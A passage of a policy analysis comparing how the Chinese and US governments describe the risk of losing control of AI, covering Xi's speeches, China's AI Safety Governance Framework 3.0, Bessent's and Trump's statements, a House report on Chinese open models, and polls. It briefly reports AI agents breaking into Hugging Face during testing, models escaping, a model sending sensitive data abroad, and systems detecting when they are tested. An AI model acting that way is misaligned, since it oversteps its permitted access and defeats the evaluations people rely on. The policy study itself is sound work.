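Xi's sentence in Shenzhen calls for more discussion but sets no limit or date and binds neither government. It followed remarks on drugs, illegal migrants and online fraud. The day before, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, Xi (2026) told business leaders that countries should turn their strengths in innovation, including AI, into growth. On the day he met Trump, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting*, Xi (2026) called AI and the digital economy engines of growth and encouraged "the broad application of AI". Any leader would talk about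 growth at an economic summit, so these remarks are weak evidence of insincerity. They do suggest that Xi raises human control with certain audiences and doesn't make it a condition every time he mentions AI.

### Party texts and technical standards

A 2024 resolution by the Party's Central Committee calls on officials to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" (quoted in translation in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), but does not describe those systems. The State Council, China's cabinet, was far more specific in 2025 about spreading AI. Its "AI Plus" plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and foreign cooperation, according to *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026).

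Cowhig also translates part of a September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, who runs China's main intelligence service as minister of state security. Chen calls AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers. He describes Xi's policy as treating innovation as the driving force and security as the "baseline requirement", a minimum that development must always meet. He wants China to quickly set up a system for preventing and controlling AI risks.

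*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes six risks that Chen lists. The first is to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", which hostile people can threaten by using AI to produce political rumors cheaply and in bulk. The others are cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls and monopolies, the use of algorithms in running society, and military AI. Chen does not list loss of control separately. A security minister would naturally start with enemies, but Chen is also the official who would have to deal with an escaped system.

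The clearest official language on loss of control comes from much further down the hierarchy. The day after Chen's article appeared, a national standards committee known as TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), its guidance for developers and users. The first two versions came out in 2024 and 2025. According to the new preface, AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The preface calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of that progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. One of the framework's five principles is "preventing loss of control", and an appendix deals with the risks of AI agents.

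This is close to the worry that Rendall and colleagues describe, and it comes from a committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The same text makes promoting innovation the first priority. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) gives the framework's guiding principle as strengthening risk awareness and keeping AI safe and controllable. The drafters evidently took this from Xi, who had used almost the same words in July. "Safe and controllable" is also an old phrase in Chinese technology policy, where it often means equipment that foreigners cannot tamper with or cut off.

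The framework is guidance, not law. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television that regulators can still judge companies against it, according to a transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said the new version focuses on agents because models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and what they do online can now affect the physical world.

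China has a binding rule that AI services for the public must pass a government security review and register before launch, as Martin notes. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a review at launch would have come too late to prevent it.

### A common danger or an American one

Chinese scholars at leading universities generally describe the danger as common to both countries. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua University report (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), sets out ways for the two governments to cooperate. Sun Chenghao, one of the contributors, hopes that attention to risk can turn rivals into "co-risk bearers", a term close to the idea of shared exposure. Sun puts loss of control over advanced AI first among the technical risks that the two countries share, but also lists much milder problems,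 such as "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots make.

Four scholars write in Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) that AI risk may become an issue that transcends the two countries' geopolitical interests, since no country can remain immune. People's Daily Online (2026), an arm of the Party's newspaper, also wrote that no country can be immune. Sources this close to the Party would probably not keep repeating the idea if leaders disliked it.

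The specific threats Chinese officials name tend to be American. Chen singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find software weaknesses and build attacks. He did not accuse anyone of using either against China. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

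These two ways of talking are about different dangers. Chen fears that people will use a powerful American model against Chinese power stations, which a treaty against loss of control would do nothing to prevent. The scholars fear systems that nobody is directing. Beijing can consistently hold that the second danger is shared and that the United States creates the first. But ministers' articles illustrate the first danger with names and examples, while officials mostly describe the second in general terms, which is a problem for the argument from shared exposure.

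The incidents of 2026 could have changed how Beijing describes the risk, since the models that escaped were American and Beijing could easily have said so. Xiao instead treats the Hugging Face case as a reason to cooperate, because a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the American agents. TC260 also addresses its guidelines on research and development to Chinese developers, which it would have little reason to do if its members thought only Americans could lose control of AI.

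Even so, Xiao expects talks to move faster on preventing terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation", than on loss of control. Protecting children and jobs may be the least politically sensitive topic. Malfunctions of advanced systems fall in between, with modest proposals such as shared testing methods and incident reports.

### The reply to Amodei

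On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down and for American controls on chip sales to China to stay in place. The next day Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the People's Daily, called his remarks "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports.

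On the Monday, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that he was answering a question about Amodei's essay and said all parties should work together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had also called for a slowdown that weekend, but Guo did not say whether AI companies should slow down. He did not deny that AI might escape control.

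TC260 published its framework that same Monday, so within a few hours one part of the Chinese state had criticized foreigners for spreading fear about AI and another had warned that AI might escape human control. The simplest explanation is that the ministry objected to Amodei's terms and not to the danger he described. But "fear-mongering" is a careless word for a government to use if it wants its own officials and companies to take the danger seriously.

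Suspicion of talk about AI safety was already widespread in China. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that talks on AI safety could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. In the July speech where he called for human control, Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, told People's Daily Online that some Americans describe Chinese AI as a threat to justify containment and rally allies against China.

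Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, expected the United States to use the talks to lock other countries into permanent disadvantage, according to a July survey of Chinese commentary by Asia Times. Chen also expected it to refuse any compromise on access to technology and relief from export controls, which were what China really wanted.

Chinese analysts have some evidence for this suspicion. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips since October 2022, and the officials who made the rules usually gave national security as the reason. The Fudan scholars cite Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, who thinks that safety talks could help relations but that Washington should tighten export controls at the same time to extend its lead. This is close to the policy Yuyuan Tantian warned about. The scholars also report that American hawks suspect China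 of joining such talks to buy time to catch up.

If Chinese officials sincerely suspect Americans of exploiting the danger, that suspicion is a bigger obstacle than doubt about the danger would be. Better evidence could persuade officials who doubt the danger, but those with this suspicion already think it is real and would take better evidence as a sign of how far the Americans might go.

### What visitors and researchers found

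Three American specialists went to Shanghai and Beijing for six days in April 2026 to argue that losing control of AI threatens both countries. Steven Kelly is a former White House cybersecurity official, Mark Beall directed AI strategy at a Pentagon center, and Karson Elmgren studies China's AI policy. They spoke at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry. Beall drew on both Confucian and Western ideas of restraint. Elmgren explained how developers can monitor systems too complex for people to check unaided, and Kelly presented a method borrowed from intelligence work for spotting early signs of loss of control.

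Kelly, Beall and Elmgren came home from their visit convinced that there was a basis for structured talks. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they say that they "listened carefully", but they give almost no account of what they heard, name no Chinese counterpart and describe no disagreement. That discretion may be necessary for frank conversation, but it leaves readers with the judgment of three people who wanted talks to succeed and who mostly met people willing to discuss the subject with Americans. Their visit shows that such people are permitted to discuss the topic, but it reveals little about the leadership.

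Counts of published research avoid the risk that hosts are only being polite. Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Thorbecke. The percentage does not show how large the field is, and Chinese AI research as a whole may also have grown. Paper counts also don't measure quality. They reflect what scientists choose to study, and perhaps what funders will pay for, so they are only indirect evidence of what the Politburo fears.

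Concordia's other figure seems more informative because it covers what companies do. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year. The other five may have tested their models without publishing the results. If so, the government had not required them to publish, even though Xi was calling for early warning and monitoring.

Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 policies, company white papers and model reports from the two countries in April 2024. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and labeled each passage by the risk it discussed. They then graded the overlap between the two countries on each risk as strong, moderate or weak. The overlap was at least moderate on every major risk except privacy.

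One advantage of the method is that it excludes international declarations, so it compares what each side tells its own people rather than what it tells foreigners. But about two thirds of the documents were Chinese, and the grades rest on the researchers' judgment, with no formal test of whether different coders would agree. The overlaps the study emphasizes concern transparency and reliability, which are very different from losing control of a superintelligence. The documents also predate every version of the Chinese framework, and they include a Biden order on AI safety that Trump has since revoked.

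China's older record on catastrophic risk is mixed. It signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that misuse or loss of control could do catastrophic harm. It did not join the governments' statement at the follow-up summit in Seoul in 2024, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the pledges for companies. Chinese and foreign scientists went further in a statement from Beijing, proposing "red lines" against AI that copies itself without permission or deceives regulators.

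### Where the money goes

If Chinese leaders feared superintelligence as much as some of their scientists do, they might be wary of paying for it. China had more than 6,000 AI companies in 2025, and its core AI industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177.5 billion), according to People's Daily Online. Most of that industry has nothing to do with superintelligence, and there is no comparable public figure for the part that does.

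Much of China's effort goes into using AI rather than making it more capable. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that the country's advantage "was never about building the largest model" but lay in its many factories and uses, and that Chinese investment was going there. The State Council's plan is consistent with this. A country that mainly wants AI in its factories gives up less by accepting limits on superintelligence than one that is counting on building it first.

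China has not given up on developing frontier AI, however. Chen's article, again relaying Xi's policy, calls for the state to mobilize national resources for a "systemic leap" in the country's AI capabilities. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai talk publicly about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, though Xiao notes that they also stress safety evaluation. In the Tsinghua report, Lu Chuanying argues that such AI is too uncertain and expensive for the state to do no more than support and regulate it. None of this contradicts Xi's statements, which pair human control with monitoring and emergency plans rather than a limit on AI capabilities.

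### Three ways to read the record

A leader could make statements like Xi's whether or not he feared losing control of AI. In a trust dilemma, even an indifferent leader would have a reason to make them, because a state that seems afraid of losing control reassures its rival that it will hold back. Conduct is better evidence of a government's motive when it would harm the interests of a government with a different motive.

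Real concern is the best explanation for the technical framework, which is written for Chinese companies and includes a warning about self-improvement that gains China nothing abroad. Concern also explains why Xi raised the subject with Trump again in November, after the summit they had prepared for. It explains less well why the guidance is optional or why half the leading developers reported no evaluations. The Chinese government may be sincerely concerned but give growth and political control higher priority, as Chen's order of risks suggests.

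A more cynical reading is that China wants to slow the leader. In the models of racing, a state that is behind gains from an agreement that permanently freezes the contest. If that were China's aim, Beijing should welcome American calls for a slowdown, but it rebuffed the three that came in one weekend in September. The rebuffs count against the cynical reading, but less than they seem to, because Amodei's version would have kept China short of chips while everyone slowed down. A state that is behind could reject those terms and still want a freeze on better ones.

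Many Chinese writers do not see their country as a laggard that needs a freeze. The Fudan scholars cite a comparison of leading models that put the American lead at only 2.7 percent in March 2026, and Global Times wrote in July that America's "panic makes sense". A government that expects to catch up soon has less use for a freeze than for chips, and access to technology is the demand Chinese commentators make most often.

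China also wants a larger part in writing the rules for AI. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, won a UN resolution on helping poorer countries with AI in 2024, and opened the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026. Global Times promised that China would earn "the standing it deserves" in shaping AI's norms. This motive would explain the emphasis on inclusiveness and the July speech to an international audience. It would also explain the lack of detail, since a country can gain standing from a principle without saying how to carry it out. Xiao, who is sympathetic, complained in September that Beijing had not published a clear agenda for its talks with Washington. The motive explains the November meeting less well, because Xi was speaking there to one man who has little interest in global institutions.

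The Chinese government's record so far fits a mixture of concern and ambition better than a plan to slow the United States. A government can believe in a danger and also enjoy the prestige of warning about it. Its future decisions should be better evidence of its motives than further speeches. The table gives a judgment of how well some possible decisions would fit each motive.

| If Beijing were to | Real concern | Slowing the leader | Standing |
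|---|---|---|---|
| Require Chinese companies to test for loss of control before using new models internally | Expected | Surprising | Possible |
| Withhold the weights of the strongest Chinese models for safety reasons | Expected | Surprising | Surprising |
| Propose a ceiling that only American models are close to | Possible | Expected | Possible |
| Make relief from chip controls the price of safety cooperation | Possible | Expected | Possible |
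| Accept a joint rule drafted mostly by Americans | Expected | Possible | Surprising |

The decision on weights would be the most revealing, because open models win China customers and goodwill in poorer countries, and withholding the best ones would give up some of both. The new framework already moves slightly toward restricting open models. The state television interview mentions bans on certain ways of downloading and using them. These bans restrict users but do not stop companies from publishing the models.

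Foreigners can easily find the motive they are looking for in Chen's article. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented it to English readers as a plea for the healthy and orderly development of AI, while Martin's headline presented it as a spy chief pointing at American models. Both descriptions are accurate, and an American official could cite the article as evidence for or against the view that China shares the fear of losing control of AI.

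## How the United States government describes the risk

The clearest official American statements about losing control of AI date from the autumn of 2023, and the administration that made them has left office. Since then, officials have dropped the subject, returned to it and argued about it in public. The argument from shared exposure depends on the risk of an AI system that nobody can control, but American officials also use the word "risk" for at least two other dangers, a criminal or terrorist with a powerful model and China.

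### From Bletchley to the Action Plan

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. The order gave three examples of what might make such a model dangerous. It could help amateurs build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or use deception to evade human control. Two days later the United States joined China and 26 other countries in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of loss of control over AI.

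The order put duties on American companies, so it treated loss of control as something Americans might cause. Biden's officials also saw AI as a contest. They had restricted chip sales to China a year before the order, and the first objective of their October 2024 national security memorandum was to lead the world in safe AI.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order that made "global AI dominance" the goal. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

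The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, kept more of the earlier concerns about AI than its title suggests. It recommended testing advanced models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and weapons-making, and funding research on how to understand and control AI. It justified that research on the grounds that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given answer, which makes AI hard to rely on in defense. That is a concern about unpredictability, and it falls short of a fear that AI might escape human control. The plan treated loss of control as a research problem but China as a threat, telling officials to check Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

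### What Mythos changed

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company at first released it only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent initially welcomed it as a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead of China, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*.

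Within weeks Mythos was also a problem for the Treasury. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that banks were urgently repairing their software and that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt the financial system. The Treasury worked with the 11 largest banks to fix their weaknesses and planned to do the same with smaller ones. By May the model had forced the White House to rethink its AI policy, according to *Trump, Xi to huddle in China as AI race heats up* (Shapero and Nazzaro, 2026). White House officials suggested opening a channel to Beijing on AI.

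Concern about bank security brought the United States government back to AI safety, and the danger it had in mind was misuse. Speaking from the Beijing summit on May 14, Bessent said the planned talks were meant to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). A thief who uses Mythos to break into a bank has an AI that does what he wants. China and the United States may both fear that thief, but they can keep models away from him without slowing their own work, much as the superpowers kept building weapons while the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained other countries.

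In the same interview Bessent said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. Lawder adds that Bessent thought the lead was why Beijing wanted to talk about guardrails, and that he planned to put American practices and values into the rules and then spread them to the rest of the world.

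This reverses the traditional view of arms control, since Bessent thinks inequality made the talks possible. It also does not support the argument from shared exposure, because if both governments feared uncontrollable AI, each would have a reason to talk whichever was ahead. His explanation rests on bargaining strength and implies that the talks would lose their basis if China caught up. He may have explained the talks this way partly to protect himself politically at home. Kennedy's officials presented the test ban to the Senate as a way of staying ahead, though they had other reasons for wanting it.

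### The president and his Treasury secretary

ABC News reported in September that Trump has repeatedly said the nation that leads in AI "wins". Bessent took a similar position for much of 2026. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In early September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

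Taken literally, Bessent's remark makes defeat as bad as catastrophe. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with this view has a W of 1 and a C of 0. With a lead of 0.2, it would still pause if China did, provided the pause preserved its lead, but it would race if China raced. It would also refuse to freeze the contest permanently, because that requires a C of at least 2.23. Bessent was speaking at an event held by Breitbart, a conservative news site, and probably did not mean the remark literally.

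His tone had changed a week later, when he told Axios that the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks". His statement began by noting that America was still the leader (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). On September 20, he met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and then proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. He said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026).

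That same week Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On September 24, the day of his White House summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these posts with the proposal Trump's Treasury secretary had just made.

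Two days after the summit, and a day after the White House announced the incident channel, Trump compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" about global warming and Russia and said the country would not slow down. He also explained why he would rather not work with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports these remarks.

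Trump and Bessent both start from the American lead, but Bessent thinks it lets the United States talk on its own terms, while Trump thinks talking would give some of it away. They differ less on policy than on tone. Bessent has not proposed that the government slow anything down, and in October he said that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). He also says he is conducting the talks at Trump's direction. The president may simply be reassuring voters and industry while his Treasury secretary makes a practical arrangement that concedes little.

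By November Trump had softened slightly. He told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want any that left the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*. He was wrong about China, which requires a government security review before AI services launch to the public. In Shenzhen on November 19, he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

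### Shared risks, with no illusions

Bessent's fullest statement came on November 10, at a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Most of the speech was about trade, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), but one passage dealt with the new dialogue on "superintelligence". He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. The two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct line for reporting serious incidents.

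Bessent expected the need to manage new kinds of risk to grow as the technology advanced, but he did not promise to slow down. He then warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

No other official this senior in the Trump administration has come as close as Bessent to describing AI as a common danger. But in the published accounts of the speech, he does not explain what the shared risks are. A line for reporting incidents suggests that he had accidents in mind, and "human judgment" in command is close to Xi's favorite phrase. Preventing misunderstanding is a separate aim. It was also the aim of the Cold War hotline, which was useful even to governments that did not intend to disarm. The setting was also friendly, since the committee exists to promote contact with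 China and Bessent was about to leave for a summit there.

On November 20, back from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. In the same interview he praised Trump and Xi for agreeing that AI should not take major military actions on its own, and said this had nothing to do with competition (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Four days earlier the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

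The United States can, without contradiction, share China's fear of an accidental war and also fear cyberattacks by people using Chinese models. But a lead in AI is a poor defense against an American system that escapes human control, because the leading country is the most likely to build such a system first.

### Loss of control as the companies' problem

Bessent spoke most directly about loss of control in an Axios interview in early October. He said his talks with He Lifeng had covered uncontrolled AI agents, as well as groups that might use AI for cyber or biological attacks (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Bessent thought the Chinese had not realized how powerful their own open models were. He said one thing that had changed their minds was an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

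Bessent believes that Beijing now recognizes a danger that comes from Chinese models. He described them as 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones, "without guardrails", and available anywhere in the world. Many Chinese officials also see a shared danger, but they believe the Americans are its source. If each government expects the other to be careless, each will want an agreement that mostly restricts the other.

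According to Brown, the interviewer also asked about executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, while Stan describes the question as one about executives who want regulation. Bessent answered, "Well, then they should slow down." He called for "safe acceleration", said that people at the laboratories had to accept responsibility, and criticized "alarmism without solutions". He said that government reviews of new models were voluntary, but that the administration reserved the right to step in if a company went ahead despite safety concerns. At about the same time, Trump announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

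Trump dismissed the danger, but Bessent treated it as the companies' responsibility. That view has some merit, since the companies know their models best and can stop a test the same day. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. But a company that slows down alone bears the full burden while the whole world shares the benefit, which is why the executives were asking governments to coordinate. If loss of control would harm two countries, it makes little sense to leave the decision to a firm that would suffer little of that harm.

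AI also seems to have ranked below trade on the diplomatic agenda. Before the September summit, American officials had hoped for at least one round of talks devoted to AI and a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. They were concerned about rogue models as well as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). After many delays, they had to fit AI into a meeting about trade.

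### The House report on Chinese models

On the day Bessent spoke to CNBC, the Republican chairmen of the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published an investigation of Chinese open-weight models. They drew on hearings, classified briefings and information from three American companies that use the models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

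Airbnb told US lawmakers that Chinese models helped handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought one family would take six months to replace. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

The House Select Committee on China announced its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) under the headline "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare Chinese models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost billions of dollars. The chairmen's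 five findings are that Chinese models are already widespread, that price and performance explain why, that much of China's progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models, that Beijing is deliberately making the world dependent on it, and that the risks are growing.

The last finding comes nearest to the problem of control. The chairmen warn that as the models improve, their behavior and security may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". AI researchers say much the same about every advanced model, since some systems can tell when they are being tested. The chairmen treat it as a reason to distrust models from China. This concern has a real basis, because a Chinese developer could deliberately hide a weakness in a model, and American users would struggle to find it. But a model that carries out its maker's secret instructions is still under its maker's control,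 even though its user doesn't control it.

The remedies make the difference clearer. The chairmen's first recommendation is to build an American alternative that companies could also download and adapt. Bessent too said in September that the country needed more open models to compete with China. Recommending more open models makes sense if the danger is dependence on a rival, but someone mainly worried about loss of control would hesitate to do so, because open models are no easier to recall or control when Americans publish them.

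The committees found that running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Hosting the model there would not stop it from misbehaving on its own.

### The next Congress and the voters

In June Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI race in *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article posted on Senator Jim Banks' website. By September some lawmakers were calling for a slower pace and hoping that Trump and Xi would reach an agreement on AI.

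Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January 2027, so Moolenaar, Garbarino and Mast will lose their committee chairs. A Democratic majority makes a domestic AI safety law more likely, although the law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. The new majority is less likely to change how Congress sees China. The chip controls began under a Democratic president, and a Democrat who wants strict rules for OpenAI can also want to keep Chinese models out of American companies. A domestic law would not depend on China facing the same danger, though it might reassure Chinese officials who worry about American laboratories.

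The public is more worried about control than the president is. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center in Chicago. In the poll, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. About half rated promoting innovation as that important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. Two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

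Respondents to such a poll can call every aim important because they don't have to choose between them. A Politico poll the same month came closer to the choice governments face. In that poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were nonetheless split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk, with Trump's voters especially keen to keep the lead. Many Americans therefore seem to accept that loss of control is possible without accepting that avoiding it matters more than winning. A CBS News poll also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

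None of these figures measures support for an agreement with China, and people may interpret "human control" differently. Someone afraid of losing a job to a machine could agree that people should stay in charge of AI without having thought about a system that escapes their control.

Many Americans also disagree with officials about which country leads in AI. *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) reports on a Pew survey, published in July, in which more than a third of Americans named China as the world leader. A president who told them that an agreement preserved the American lead would first have to persuade them that the United States was ahead.

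### How far Washington treats the danger as common

The table gives a judgment of which danger weighed most in each statement and what policy it supported.

| | Main danger | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | American companies report their tests |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Falling behind China | Faster development, with some testing |
| Bessent, May 2026 | Misuse by non-state groups | Talks on American terms |
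| Trump, September 2026 | Falling behind China | No brakes |
| Bessent, October 2026 | Misuse, uncontrolled agents, Chinese open models | Incident channel and voluntary care by companies |
| Bessent, November 10, 2026 | Unspecified shared risks | Incident channel and exchanges on testing |
| House chairmen, November 20, 2026 | Chinese models | American substitutes |

The US government treats AI accidents as enough of a shared risk to justify a direct line to Beijing, but it does not treat loss of control as a shared danger that would justify limits on American AI. Even Biden's order, the strongest of these documents on the subject, asked companies to report what they were building but did not limit what they could build.

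The government has therefore met only part of the argument's third premise, because the president dismisses a danger that his chief negotiator has discussed with the Chinese. It has not met the fourth, because no senior official has said that avoiding loss of control matters more than staying ahead. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University proposed a lower standard. She said Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement and only had to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries", according to an Associated Press story that ABC News republished. Bessent has acknowledged those risks, but Trump was still talking about hoaxes two days after the summit.

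## What makes the sense of shared danger last or fade

An agreement on AI would have to last for years, but the American view of the danger has sometimes changed within days. Trump revoked Biden's safety order on his first day back in office, and in September 2026 Bessent took about a week to go from fearing mainly a Chinese lead to talking about shared risks. This new sense of shared danger could presumably fade just as quickly.

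A government's restraint also depends on what it thinks its rival believes. In a trust dilemma, each side holds back only while it expects the other to, so a government that still fears uncontrollable AI may start racing because it thinks its rival no longer does. If something might change governments' minds about the danger, it therefore matters which side would change its mind first and whether the other could tell.

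### Is the fear of losing control growing?

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, and that a moratorium may therefore be closer than people assume. Their evidence begins in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In polls that year, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 61 percent of Americans thought it posed risks to humanity. Governments then acted, and Roussel and colleagues cite Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley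 Declaration, the new British and American safety institutes, and a May 2024 agreement by eleven countries and the European Union to form a network of such institutes.

Roussel and colleagues cite good evidence that concern grew in 2023, but it is much weaker evidence about 2026, when their paper came out. Their most recent item is a Future of Life Institute poll from October 2025, in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. They describe a steady progression from expert alarm to new institutions "by 2025", but leave out the American reversal that year. They also say almost nothing about the Chinese government's views, although a mutual pause in their model needs two willing governments.

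Each poll also gives only a single reading, which can show how worried people were but not whether they were becoming more worried. The polls don't measure C, which is how bad losing control would be compared with the value of winning. Someone can be very worried about extinction and still put winning first, as many respondents to Politico's September 2026 poll apparently did. Two of the seven researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter and the latest poll. That is a reason to want evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

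The paper's conclusion may still be right because of what has happened since it was published. Ten days before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. Judging by officials' public statements, concern in Washington rose in 2023, fell in 2025 and partly recovered in 2026. Beijing can infer little from that history about what an American government will believe in 2029.

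### How groups respond to a common danger

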